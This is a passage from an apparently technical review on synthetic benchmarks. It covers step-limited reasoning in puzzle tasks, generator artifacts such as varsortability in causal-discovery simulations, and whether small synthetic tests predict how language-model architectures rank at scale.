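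A thesis with the same main title, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), goes further and says it proves a hard limit on transformer reasoning at 19 to 31 steps. That limit can't be general, because GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in one answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out about 200 correct river crossings. These results don't contradict the measurements on swaps, since both tasks require a model to keep track of much less information than the order of 16 items. But they show that the number of reliable steps depends on the task, and nobody has shown that the architecture fixes the limit for any of these tasks.

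### A few hard steps

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) examined which steps go wrong. They used Hanoi and Checker Jumping, put the best strategy in the prompt and allowed no tools. Their Checker Jumping strategy requires no search, unlike the algorithm in the Apple study. In one method, they requested each move separately and gave the model only the rules, the strategy and the current position, so earlier mistakes couldn't influence it through the text.

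In Tower of Hanoi, errors were spread fairly evenly across steps. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. In Checker Jumping, errors were concentrated in a few steps, which o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got wrong more than half the time once the puzzle was large enough. Most steps were almost free of errors.

This difference determines whether voting helps. Suppose a program repeatedly asks a model for the same move and accepts the first answer to lead by three votes, and that whenever the model is wrong, it makes the same mistake. Voting raises the accuracy of a model that is right 92% of the time to 99.9%, but lowers the accuracy of one that is right 40% of the time to 23%. Requiring a larger lead would lower the second model's accuracy further.

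Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, first prompts the model for the next move several times. If the answers disagree, LEAD has the model predict eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before, and combines the predictions for the next move. Predicting ahead gives the model a chance to correct a wrong move, because such a move often leads to trouble a few moves later. The table shows the percentage of Checker Jumping puzzles solved, with both models set to low reasoning effort.

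| Model | Checkers per colour | One move per request | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15 and almost all with 16. A researcher who stopped at the first complete failure would have reported a threshold of 15 and missed the recovery at 16. The failure at 15, where a solution takes 255 moves, doesn't show that the model can't handle solutions that long, since the puzzles it solved at 16 take 288.

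The hard steps also differed from model to model. If the puzzle itself or a limit shared by all transformers made certain positions hard, the models should have failed in similar places. Pushkin and Abbé conclude that the difficulty lies in the individual models, and suggest combining several so that one can handle the steps where another fails.

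## Clues the generator leaves by accident

A method can score well on synthetic data without having the ability under test, because the generator may have introduced an unintended regularity, such as a link between the length of a problem and its answer. Such a regularity is known as a generator artifact, and a method that relies on it may fail on data that lack it.

Researchers have studied this most closely in causal discovery, where a method infers from a table of measurements which variables cause which. Its output is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. The true graph behind real data is rarely known, so most tests use simulations. The generator draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random weight, and calculates each variable as the weighted sum of its causes plus noise.

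### Sorting variables by their variance

Suppose A causes B. A has variance 1, and B equals 1.5 times A plus independent noise of variance 1, so

Var(B) = 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25

A rule that always draws the arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one correctly draws it from A to B. Measuring A in units ten times smaller, such as millimetres instead of centimetres, makes its values ten times as large and raises its variance to 100, so the same rule then draws the arrow from B to A. A change of units can't change which variable is the cause, so the rule was right only because of the units used in the simulation.

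*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed how often this rule works on simulated data. It defines varsortability as the share of directed paths in the graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting as half. At 1, sorting by variance gives a correct causal order. At 0.5, the variances give no information about the order, and at 0, sorting by variance gives the order backwards.

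Average varsortability was above 0.94 in the linear simulations, which followed common practice, and above 0.71 in common non-linear ones. It is high because each variable receives variance from its causes and adds its own noise. The weights typically have absolute values between 0.5 and 2, so two thirds of them are above 1 in size and amplify the variance they pass on.

To test how well a method could do using this alone, the researchers wrote a trivial baseline called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it using a regression that drops weak predictors, and treats the remaining predictors as causes. On the raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods that use gradient-based optimisation to search for the whole graph.

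The researchers then standardised the data, rescaling every variable to a variance of 1. Sortnregress then did no better than using a random order, and NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did far worse than before. Both minimise squared prediction error, and an arrow into a variable with high variance usually reduces that error most. The optimisation therefore tends to draw arrows from low variance to high, much as sortnregress does. On real measurements of proteins in cells, varsortability was only 0.57, and no method consistently beat the others, although some had in the simulations.

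### A clue that survives rescaling

Standardising the finished data removes the differences in variance but leaves other traces of the causal order. This happens, for example, in a chain of four variables where each is 1.5 times the one before plus noise of variance 1. The table also gives R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the other variables explains.

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
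|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 3.25 | 8.31 | 19.70 |
| Share of variance from its own noise | 100% | 31% | 12% | 5% |
| R² | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| R² with standardisation at every step | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Later variables are easier to predict because their own noise makes up a smaller share of their variance. Rescaling the variables doesn't change R², and sorting them by R² gives the order X₁, X₂, X₄, X₃, which puts only one of the six pairs in the wrong order.

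Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, found this pattern in many common simulations. They define R²-sortability like varsortability, but with R² in place of variance, which gives the chain a score of 5/6 (0.83). Their new baseline sorts by R² instead of variance, and on standardised data it did at least as well as established methods when R²-sortability was close to 1.

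The protein data had an R²-sortability of 0.82, which seems to suggest that the pattern occurs in nature too. But sorting by R² didn't help much. The resulting graphs gave wrong predictions for about 48 pairs of variables on average, compared with 53 for a graph with no arrows and 44 for PC, an older method that tests which variables are independent. One dataset with 11 variables can't show how common the pattern is in real data.

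### Repairs that create new patterns

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) proposed standardising each variable as soon as the generator produces it, before calculating its effects. For the chain, shown in the last row of the table, noise now makes up 31% of every variable after the first. The sequence of R² values is the same from either end of the chain, so R²-sortability is exactly 0.5. It was also close to 0.5 on the common random graphs in the paper's main tests.

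NOTEARS did better on Ormaniec and colleagues' data than on data standardised only at the end. Neither kind of data contains the variance clue, so part of the method's earlier drop in score must have another cause. They point out that standardising at the end leaves some variables with almost no noise, while NOTEARS works best when all variables have similar amounts. A fall in score after a repair therefore doesn't measure only a method's reliance on the clue.

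*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* also tests AVICI, a neural network trained for causal discovery on simulated data that was standardised after it was generated. AVICI did worse on the internally standardised data, which suggests that it had learned to use the R² pattern.

In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) tested the internally standardised generator on denser graphs, where R² tended to fall along the causal order instead of rising. A method can exploit this reversed pattern just as well by sorting the other way. They compared several repairs with their own generator, UUMC, and found some pattern in each.

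| Generator | Variance along the causal order | R² along the causal order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard simulation | rises | rises |
| Rescaling as if causes were independent | falls | falls |
| Half of each variable's variance from noise | no trend | falls |
| Internal standardisation | no trend | falls slightly, more in dense graphs |
| DAG Onion, which samples correlations first | falls | rises slightly in sparse graphs, falls slightly in dense ones |
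| UUMC | no trend | falls slightly |

Herman and colleagues argue that a slight fall in R² is natural. Suppose a cause has variance 1 and each of its effects equals the cause plus separate noise of variance 1. One effect explains half of the cause's variance, and ten effects explain 91%, because their noise averages out. But if a variable has no effects and 20% of its variance is noise, its R² can't exceed 0.8, however many causes it has.

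On this view, a generator should reproduce the patterns we would expect in real data, rather than remove every usable pattern. We would not expect variance to rise along the causal order, because units are arbitrary and the number of earlier causes in a graph depends on how far back the modeller chose to go.

UUMC also changed the scores in ways that the sorting patterns don't explain. BOSS, a method that searches over causal orders, did notably worse on UUMC data than on internally standardised data, although the two have similar sorting patterns. Herman and colleagues suspect the cause is the range of the weights relative to the noise, which internal standardisation restricts but UUMC doesn't.

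Another clue comes from the random graphs themselves, so changing the weights or the noise can't remove it. In *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) define a variable's relatives as the variable itself, its ancestors, and all of their descendants. If A and B both cause C, then A has two relatives (A and C), B has two (B and C), and C has all three. The number of relatives never falls from cause to effect, and in random graphs with about one to five arrows per variable it usually rises. A method can estimate this number by counting how many other variables each variable correlates with.

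A baseline that sorts by this count performed nearly as well as FLOP, a leading search method, on internally standardised data with one or two arrows per variable, a very common choice in the literature. In the same experiments, internally standardised data had high R²-sortability, the opposite of what Herman and colleagues report. The weights may explain the difference. Reisach and colleagues drew only positive weights in 2026, so correlated causes reinforce each other, whereas Ormaniec and colleagues drew both positive and negative ones.

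Unlike using the units, using the number of relatives isn't cheating. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the number rises along every arrow, the pattern of independences between variables is enough to determine the whole graph. Such graphs are easy to recover, but real ones may not be. On the same 0-to-1 scale, the real graphs they checked ranged from 0.50 to 0.96, so results on typical random graphs could be far too optimistic for some applications.

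The choice of graphs can decide which method wins. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026), FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM on random graphs of 50 variables, although the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. On simple chains, FLOP had to guess the direction of the arrows, and DirectLiNGAM won. Kugler and colleagues argue that the field has no agreed standard for which assumptions about data are acceptable, and that benchmarks include such assumptions without stating them. They want benchmarks that openly vary the assumptions and report where each method fails.

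### Logic problems from two samplers

Clues can also come from the way a generator picks its problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on simple logic problems. In each problem, the model gets some facts and rules and must decide whether a statement follows from them. For example, "Alice is evil" follows from "Alice is smart" and "If smart, evil". The words have no meaning beyond the rules, and the hardest problems need six steps of deduction.

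The researchers had to choose how to sample the problems, because over 99.99% of possible ones have the maximum number of statements and rules. They wrote two samplers. The rules-first sampler draws facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The answers-first sampler decides at random which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that agree. Both can produce every problem in the set, and the correct way to solve a problem doesn't depend on which sampler produced it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the number of steps.

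| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Each model is nearly perfect on its own sampler's problems and much worse on the other's. In the third row, the score is higher at six steps than at two, which is hard to explain if the model works through the steps in order. The model trained on rules-first problems does better on problems with few steps from the other sampler, so it has learned something more general, but what it learned fails as the number of steps grows.

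Training on both samplers didn't solve the problem. The model again did well on new problems from the mixture, with 95.6% accuracy at six steps. But when the researchers changed the answers-first sampler slightly, so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%.

One clue is the number of rules. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules more often have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model can therefore do better than chance by counting rules. Almost any sampler will produce this clue, even if it was built without mistakes, but the clue's strength varies from one sampler to another.

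Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rules-first data in which the number of rules barely predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. At six steps, the original model scored 95.5% on the ordinary data and 88.3% on the balanced data. They say that only the model's use of the clue can explain this drop. But a model trained on the balanced data also scored lower on it, at 94.4% compared with 97.0% on the ordinary data, so the balanced problems seem to be slightly harder, which could account for 2.6 points of the original model's 7.2-point drop.

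Balanced training did help the model generalise. Its accuracy on six-step problems from the answers-first sampler rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, which still leaves a large gap. The number of facts and the average length of the rules are also clues, and they are stronger together. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts and a certain average rule length, 97.5% have the answer "true". Balancing the answers would mean discarding 95% of these problems, so the generator would have to produce 20 times as many, or about 56 times as many if the number of rules is also fixed at 58. Balancing can remove a few known clues, but removing them all would soon require too many generated problems.

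### Checking a generator

The easiest check is a trivial baseline that can use only the suspected clue. In *Composable Causality*, Ferdous and Gani (2026) ran one on their own benchmark for causal discovery in time series, where varsortability was 0.93 for arrows between variables at the same moment. They compared the best method, DYNOTEARS, with a version of sortnregress and with the same regression with the variables in random order. The table gives the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

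| Method | Raw data | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sortnregress | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The random order does well because causes come before effects, so time settles the direction of most arrows. Only one to three of the four to eight arrows in each graph connect variables at the same moment. Without this control, 0.82 on the standardised data would look good, but it is only 0.03 better than a random order. On the raw data, DYNOTEARS beats the random order by 0.20, and sorting by variance beats it by 0.14. Retuning DYNOTEARS for the standardised data recovered less than 0.01, so unsuitable settings don't explain its drop. The changed noise levels that Ormaniec and colleagues describe might explain part of it.

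A method can beat such a baseline and still rely partly on the same clue. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) compares its method, GLIDE, with sorting by variance and by R² on graphs of 500 variables. GLIDE beat sorting by variance in three of four settings, and the paper concludes that GLIDE's performance is relatively independent of these clues. The comparison shows that GLIDE does more than sort by variance, but it may also be using the variances. Comparing its scores on the same data before and after standardisation would test this more directly.

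Baselines and standardisation only work for clues that someone has thought of. A second sampler for the same task can expose a clue that nobody has identified, as it did for the logic problems. The samplers need to differ in more than their random seeds, since new problems from the same sampler contain the same clues. Since the model trained on two samplers failed on a slight variant of one of them, it's best to keep at least one sampler out of training. The same advice applies to tests in which a language model has to find a sentence in a long text, because the model can easily find a sentence that stands out from the rest without understanding it.

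Researchers also need to prove that every problem has a solution, which would have caught the impossible River Crossing puzzles. For the logic problems, Zhang and colleagues also set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps. The trained model's failures on the second sampler therefore can't come from impossible problems or too small an architecture.

In causal discovery, a problem is solvable only if the data determine the graph, and often they don't. In the earlier example of A and B, with Gaussian noise and both variables standardised, the correlation is 0.83, and "B equals 0.83 times A plus noise" and "A equals 0.83 times B plus noise" fit the data equally well. If the generator picks the direction by a fair coin flip and otherwise treats the two variables alike, no method can get more than half of such arrows right on average. A method that consistently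 does better is using a clue the generator left by accident.

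## From small synthetic tests to large language models

Training a language model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text costs roughly $100,000, so few groups can do it for every architecture they consider. A run on synthetic tasks costs 100 to 1,000 times less. If architectures ranked the same way in both kinds of run, researchers could reject most designs cheaply and keep the large runs for the best ones. To find out whether they do, researchers have to train the same designs on real text and compare the rankings.

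### A recall test that missed the gap

An early comparison of this kind showed that a popular synthetic test was too easy. Several groups were trying to replace attention with gated convolutions, which need less computation on long texts. They tested new designs on associative recall, in which a model reads pairs such as "A 6, I 9, C 7" and must then give the partner of C. Gated convolutions solved this task as well as attention did.

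In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) then trained 17 language models on the same real text. The models with attention predicted it better, by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. To find the source of this gap, the researchers picked out the tokens that a model could predict by recalling earlier text. For example, if a text mentions Tim Rice and "Tim" appears again later, the "Rice" that follows is such a token. The researchers excluded pairs so common in the training data that the model could have memorised them. The remaining tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the gap on average. The table gives the perplexity of three models with about 350 million parameters (lower is better).

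| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena (gated convolution) | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV (gated convolution) | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

RWKV predicted tokens that didn't require recall slightly better than attention did, so recall accounts for its whole deficit. For a convolution without gating, recall accounted for only about 40% of the deficit. These percentages locate the errors but don't establish their cause. Arora and colleagues found better evidence that recall was the cause when they added a sparse form of attention whose pattern depends on the input, which closed 97.4% of the gap.

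Each sequence in the old test contained one query, always at the same position, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 symbols. Arora and colleagues replaced it with multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which has several queries per sequence at varying positions and a large vocabulary. On MQAR, models with gated convolutions had to be wider to handle longer sequences, while attention models did not. This agreed with the results on real text, but the designers of MQAR already knew those results, so they had not predicted them.

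MQAR also gave misleading results for Mamba, which seemed to fail on long sequences. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, repeated the test with more than 3,000 training runs. They found that Mamba succeeds only within a narrow range of learning rates, which the original search had missed. With a finer search, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its hidden size. Attention worked over a wide range of learning rates, so a coarse search hardly affected its score.

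### Correlations with perplexity and with other benchmarks

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, tried to predict the quality of language models from a set of six synthetic tasks called MAD. Three tasks test recall, in plain form, with distracting tokens, and with keys and values that can be several tokens long. The others are copying selected tokens, compressing a sequence into a single token, and memorising fixed pairs. The researchers tested 21 small architectures, tuning each one and giving the recurrent ones equal amounts of memory. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

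Among variants of Hyena, a higher average score on MAD went with a lower perplexity for the same amount of compute. Hybrids, which alternate attention with other kinds of layer, also scored higher on the small tests and did best on real text. Results were best when a quarter of the layers were attention layers. Developers have since built many large hybrid models, including Jamba and Qwen3-Next.

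The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each Hyena variant added a component to the one before, and two measures will always correlate strongly across a handful of designs that improve step by step on both. The relationship was noisier between different families of architecture. Memorisation did not predict perplexity at all, probably because nearly every architecture did equally well on it. The ranking on real text also changed when Poli and colleagues trained on individual bytes instead of word pieces, with the transformer falling behind the alternatives, including those without attention. Each architecture has only one MAD score, so the scores can't predict both rankings.

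In *S3Eval*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead compared finished models' scores on synthetic and ordinary tests. Their generator fills a table with random entries and writes a random query in SQL, a database language, and the model has to give the result. Scores on SQL queries had a correlation of 0.991 with scores on WikiTableQuestions, a set of ordinary questions about tables. The rank correlation was 0.936, so the two tests put about 97% of pairs of models in the same order, if there were no ties. However, the researchers took the queries for this comparison from WikiTableQuestions itself, so both tests required much the same operations.

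Lei and colleagues also report strong correlations with general tests of reasoning and programming. But finished models differ greatly in size and training, and a strong model usually beats a weak one on almost any demanding test, so a correlation across such models doesn't show that the synthetic test measures a particular skill. Comparing models with similar overall scores would be more informative. The models in these early studies, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are also long out of date.

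### Sixty-four runs on real text

In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, posted in November 2026, Allen-Zhu tests the results of Part 4.1 at a larger scale. In Part 4.1, small models with different architectures had performed very differently on synthetic tasks, but most of these differences vanished when Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. Part 4.2 describes 64 new runs, using models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters and 1 or 2 trillion training tokens.

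Sixteen of the runs compare transformers with and without Canon layers, which mix each token with the three before it. The other 48 make the same comparison for three linear models: Mamba2 and improved versions of GLA and Gated DeltaNet (GDN). The original GLA and GDN can use a third of each recurrent layer's parameters for an output gate, which rescales the layer's output. The improved versions have a much smaller gate and use the saved parameters in the rest of the layer. All three linear models divide their parameters in the same way and have the same memory size. Allen-Zhu trained each configuration at its two or three best learning rates instead of repeating it with different seeds.

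Part 4.2 includes a list of the synthetic results that it tests, and the table below summarises it.

| Result in small synthetic models | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| Transformers with Canon layers and partial positional encoding cope better with longer texts | Yes | Yes |
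| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Yes, in almost every case |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Differences within noise | Yes, on the main average |
| A smaller output gate improves GLA and GDN | Not visible | Yes, in unpublished runs |
| Linear models retrieve information poorly | Some evidence | Yes |
| Linear models learn reasoning in several steps more slowly | All models fail | Nearly all models fail |

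The large runs support five of the seven predictions. Allen-Zhu published neither the synthetic results nor the comparison on real text for the smaller gate, so nobody else can check that prediction. The prediction about reasoning remains untested because all the models failed the reasoning tasks and so couldn't be ranked.

The next table shows the average score on 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense for models trained on a trillion tokens, without and with Canon layers.

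| Architecture | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| GLA | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

The gains for transformers are small but consistent. Transformers with Canon layers did better in all eight comparisons at matched learning rates, including two with 2 trillion tokens. If the layers made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256, but the comparisons are not fully independent because runs of the same size share a seed and data order. The transformers with Canon layers also apply their positional encoding to only a quarter of the usual dimensions, and the large runs don't separate the effects of the two changes.

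It is unclear why the gain appeared in these runs but not in the earlier ones. Allen-Zhu changed both the training text and the number of tokens, and acknowledges that either change could be the cause.

### How much training Canon layers save

The synthetic tests had predicted that Canon layers would help transformers, but not by how much. Part 4.2 measures the benefit in training tokens. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 60.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, at the end of training. The one with Canon layers first reached that score with about 28% fewer tokens. The reductions were 25% and 32% for the two smaller sizes, and 37% for the smallest size with 2 trillion tokens. Allen-Zhu summarises them as about 30%.

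MMLU scores fluctuate by 2 or 3 points during training, so a model may first reach a target score by chance. At 8 billion parameters, smoothing the curve still gave a saving of 25.5–28.1%, which suggests that chance contributed little. The estimate is much less stable at 1.3 billion parameters, where moving the target by one point in either direction gives savings anywhere from 21% to 46%.

A saving in tokens is also not quite a saving in time. The first implementation of Canon layers made each training step about 13% slower, which would turn a saving of 28% in tokens into one of about 19% in time:

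1 − 0.72 × 1.13 ≈ 0.19

A faster implementation added only 2–3% in a test on another model.

### Does GDN's update rule matter?

GLA and GDN both store key-value pairs in a fixed-size memory, but they write to it differently. GLA lets the old contents fade and adds the new value. GDN first looks up what the memory returns for the key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value, an update known as the delta rule. Suppose the memory returns 5 for a key and the text now pairs that key with 8. Ignoring the fading, GLA adds 8 and would later return 13, while GDN at full strength adds 3 and would return 8.

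Without Canon layers, GDN beat GLA at every size, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. With Canon layers, the two were within 0.3 points of each other and their training losses were nearly identical. Allen-Zhu concludes that GDN's delta rule may do little more than make the last few tokens easier to retrieve, which Canon layers do directly. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu had found that even Canon layers with fixed random weights gave large improvements, so the benefit does not seem to require an elaborate learned mechanism.

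But on MMLU alone, GDN with Canon layers still led GLA by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and by 1.0 at 8 billion. Those leads are not much smaller than the 1.8-point gain from adding Canon layers to the largest transformer, which Part 4.2 counts as real. With only two or three runs of each model, GDN's lead could be noise, but the scores don't show that the delta rule is useless.

The effect of Canon layers on GLA also shrinks as the models grow. The gain on the 13 tests fell from 2.8 points to 1.2 and then 0.4, and the saving in tokens fell from 62% to 40% and then 24%. For transformers, neither measure falls steadily with size. The Mamba2 results are for a modified version with half as many recurrent layers, which made it comparable with the other two. It gained clearly from Canon layers only at 3 billion parameters, and at 1.3 billion its MMLU score fell from 45.4 to 43.1.

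### Finding a birth year in 2,000 tokens of text

On the 13 standard tests, GLA and GDN with Canon layers beat even the transformers with Canon layers at every size. To check whether they have a weakness that these tests miss, Allen-Zhu wrote a small retrieval test. The prompt gives the birth years of five people in sentences such as "Ann was born in the year of 1987", and the model has to complete the same sentence for the first person. Unrelated text from Wikipedia separates the statements, and only its length varies. Allen-Zhu asks about the first person because a model could get the last one right by copying the nearest year, without matching the name. Picking one of the five years at random would give 20% accuracy.

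| Background tokens | Transformers, 8 billion (% correct) | Linear models, 8 billion (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1 | at least 99.1 |
| 500 | at least 99.5 | 94.9–98.2 |
| 2,000 | above 97 | at most 68.2 |
| 4,000 | 94.6 with Canon layers | at most 50.2 |

Every model succeeds without background text, so the linear models can interpret the question. They also have enough memory, since each layer at this size stores about a million numbers, far more than five names and years require. Allen-Zhu therefore suspects that the difficulty lies in learning. Because the question comes last, a linear model has to learn to keep the names and years in memory while it processes other text, whereas a transformer can attend directly to every earlier token. The test can't show whether the linear models fail to store the years or to read them back.

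The linear models' poor retrieval does not show up in their perplexity. At 8 billion parameters, every linear model had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the ordinary transformer. This limits what MAD's correlation can establish, because an architecture can have good perplexity and still retrieve badly.

The usual retrieval test for long texts also fails to reveal the problem. The model has to report a detail from a "needle" hidden in the text, such as a sentence that gives the "special magic number" for some word. With 500 tokens of text, all 24 configurations scored at least 99.4%. On the easiest version, the largest Mamba2 and GDN models still scored 100% with 8,000 tokens. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that such a sentence stands out from the text around it, which signals what the model should keep, whereas a birth year in a biography doesn't stand out this way.

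Needle tests can still separate weaker models. *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* (2025) used them to test linear models that had been distilled from other language models on 10 billion tokens. At a length of 2,000 tokens, one architecture scored 81.8% on the easiest version, xLSTM scored 25.2% and DeltaNet scored zero. Needle tests were too easy for the models in Part 4.2, just as single-question recall was too easy for gated convolutions.

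### Two steps of reasoning

Allen-Zhu also repeated the two-step birth-year question from Part 4.1. The model has to work out whose birth year to look up and then give that year without first writing the person's name. Every model in Part 4.1 had scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Much longer training hardly helped. Even without background text, when the whole prompt was only about 100 tokens, every configuration except the two largest transformers stayed within 5 points of chance. Different wordings and worked examples in the prompt made no noticeable difference. Allen-Zhu also tried hybrids of attention and linear layers, none of which solved the task reliably, but Part 4.2 gives no scores for them.

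The largest transformers got about 50% right, although most of this advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background. Part 4.2 concludes that no model reliably beats guessing. That is fair if "reliably" means across text lengths, but the 50% score is not luck, because the standard error on the test's 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points. Linear models of the same size stayed near chance, so the result also fits the prediction that transformers learn such reasoning sooner. This is weak evidence, because the difference appears at only one model size and nearly vanishes in longer texts.

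Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of this kind of reasoning to the training text from an early stage, but none of the 64 runs tested that advice.

### Independent checks and failed predictions

One person, Allen-Zhu, designed the synthetic tasks, the Canon layers, the retrieval and reasoning tests, and the large runs that confirmed the predictions. Development used about a million GPU-hours before the final runs, which took 1.2 million, so readers see roughly half of the work. The training recipes, the full results, and the weights of the 16 transformers are public, so anyone can repeat the tests on those models. The weights of the linear models are not public, so checking the 68.2% figure would mean training such a model again, which takes about 40,000 GPU-hours per run.

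The retrieval weakness has the best independent support. Arora and colleagues found that RWKV models with up to 7 billion parameters got much worse as the number of questions in a text grew, while attention models did not. Allen-Zhu also cites a 2024 study in which Waleffe and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Mamba2 was poor at looking up numbers in a phone book, and adding attention layers helped.

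There is less independent evidence for Canon layers. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer transformer fails at MQAR but succeeds with a simple convolution, which agrees with the gains that Canon layers brought transformers in Part 4.1. They also found that Mamba still does well on MQAR without its convolution, whereas in Part 4.1 removing the convolution from Mamba2 eliminated most of its lead over GLA. The models and tasks differ, so both results can be right, but they make it harder to say how much local mixing matters in general. Two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin, have since adopted short convolutions in similar places, which shows that other developers find the idea promising. Measuring the benefit would require matched models without the layers.

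The delta rule is the clearest case in which small tests and large runs disagree. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) found that DeltaNet, GDN's predecessor, was strong on MAD's recall tasks and weak at memorisation. Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Tasklets*, compared 24 architectures with fewer than 200,000 parameters on 16 tasks and also found that models with the delta rule recall better than GLA and similar designs. In Part 4.2, the rule gave no consistent advantage on the birth-year test. With 2,000 background tokens, the scores of the models with Canon layers were:

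| Size | GDN (% correct) | GLA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 47.9 | 48.3 |
| 3 billion | 54.9 | 71.4 |
| 8 billion | 68.2 | 66.6 |

GDN's weakness at memorisation did not carry over to the large model either. Without Canon layers, the 8-billion-parameter GDN scored 63.1% on MMLU, which depends heavily on stored knowledge, while the transformer scored 60.6%.

The disagreement about recall may have several causes. *Tasklets* asks 32 questions about each sequence and gives the models little memory, so correcting old entries may matter more there than in a test with five birth years. Zuhri and colleagues tried only three learning rates, each ten times the one before. Okpekpe and Orvieto's results suggest that such a coarse search can make a recurrent model look incapable when it is only badly tuned. Repeating the birth-year test with 5, 50 and 500 people would show whether the delta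 rule helps when memory is scarce.

*Tasklets* also found that LSTMs and GRUs were much better than attention and linear models at tracking a changing state, but poor at recall and copying. The study did not train any large language models, so it is unknown whether that ability would help them. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues did not train any for CogScale either, and their largest models had 100,000 parameters.

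The large runs in Part 4.2 were meant to check the synthetic results, but they failed to show differences in reasoning even at 8 billion parameters, so Allen-Zhu now considers the synthetic tests the better way to compare architectures. The history of Canon layers lends this some support, because an effect that was invisible at 100 billion tokens appeared at a trillion. But the argument makes the synthetic tests hard to refute, because a large run that agrees with them is taken as confirmation, while one that shows no difference is dismissed as too small. Only a large run that clearly reversed a synthetic result would count against them, and the large runs compare just four families of architecture, so there are few chances to find one.

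A screening test can also go wrong by rejecting a good design. The large runs in Part 4.2 can't reveal such mistakes, because Allen-Zhu chose new components that had already done well in small tests. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would have to take some designs that failed the synthetic tests and train them on real text.

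## From a synthetic test to robustness in the world

External validity is the degree to which a result on a test suite holds for other data, other scales or real use. Part 4.2 of Allen-Zhu's work tested it across scales. Researchers make three claims about real use, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The suite finds a real weakness | The model also fails on real cases with the same feature, and does better on similar cases without it |
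| The suite ranks models as real use would | Several models, including some with similar ordinary scores, come out in the same order on real data |
| The suite predicts how far performance will fall | Predicted scores are close to real ones, with each kind of case as common in the test as in use |

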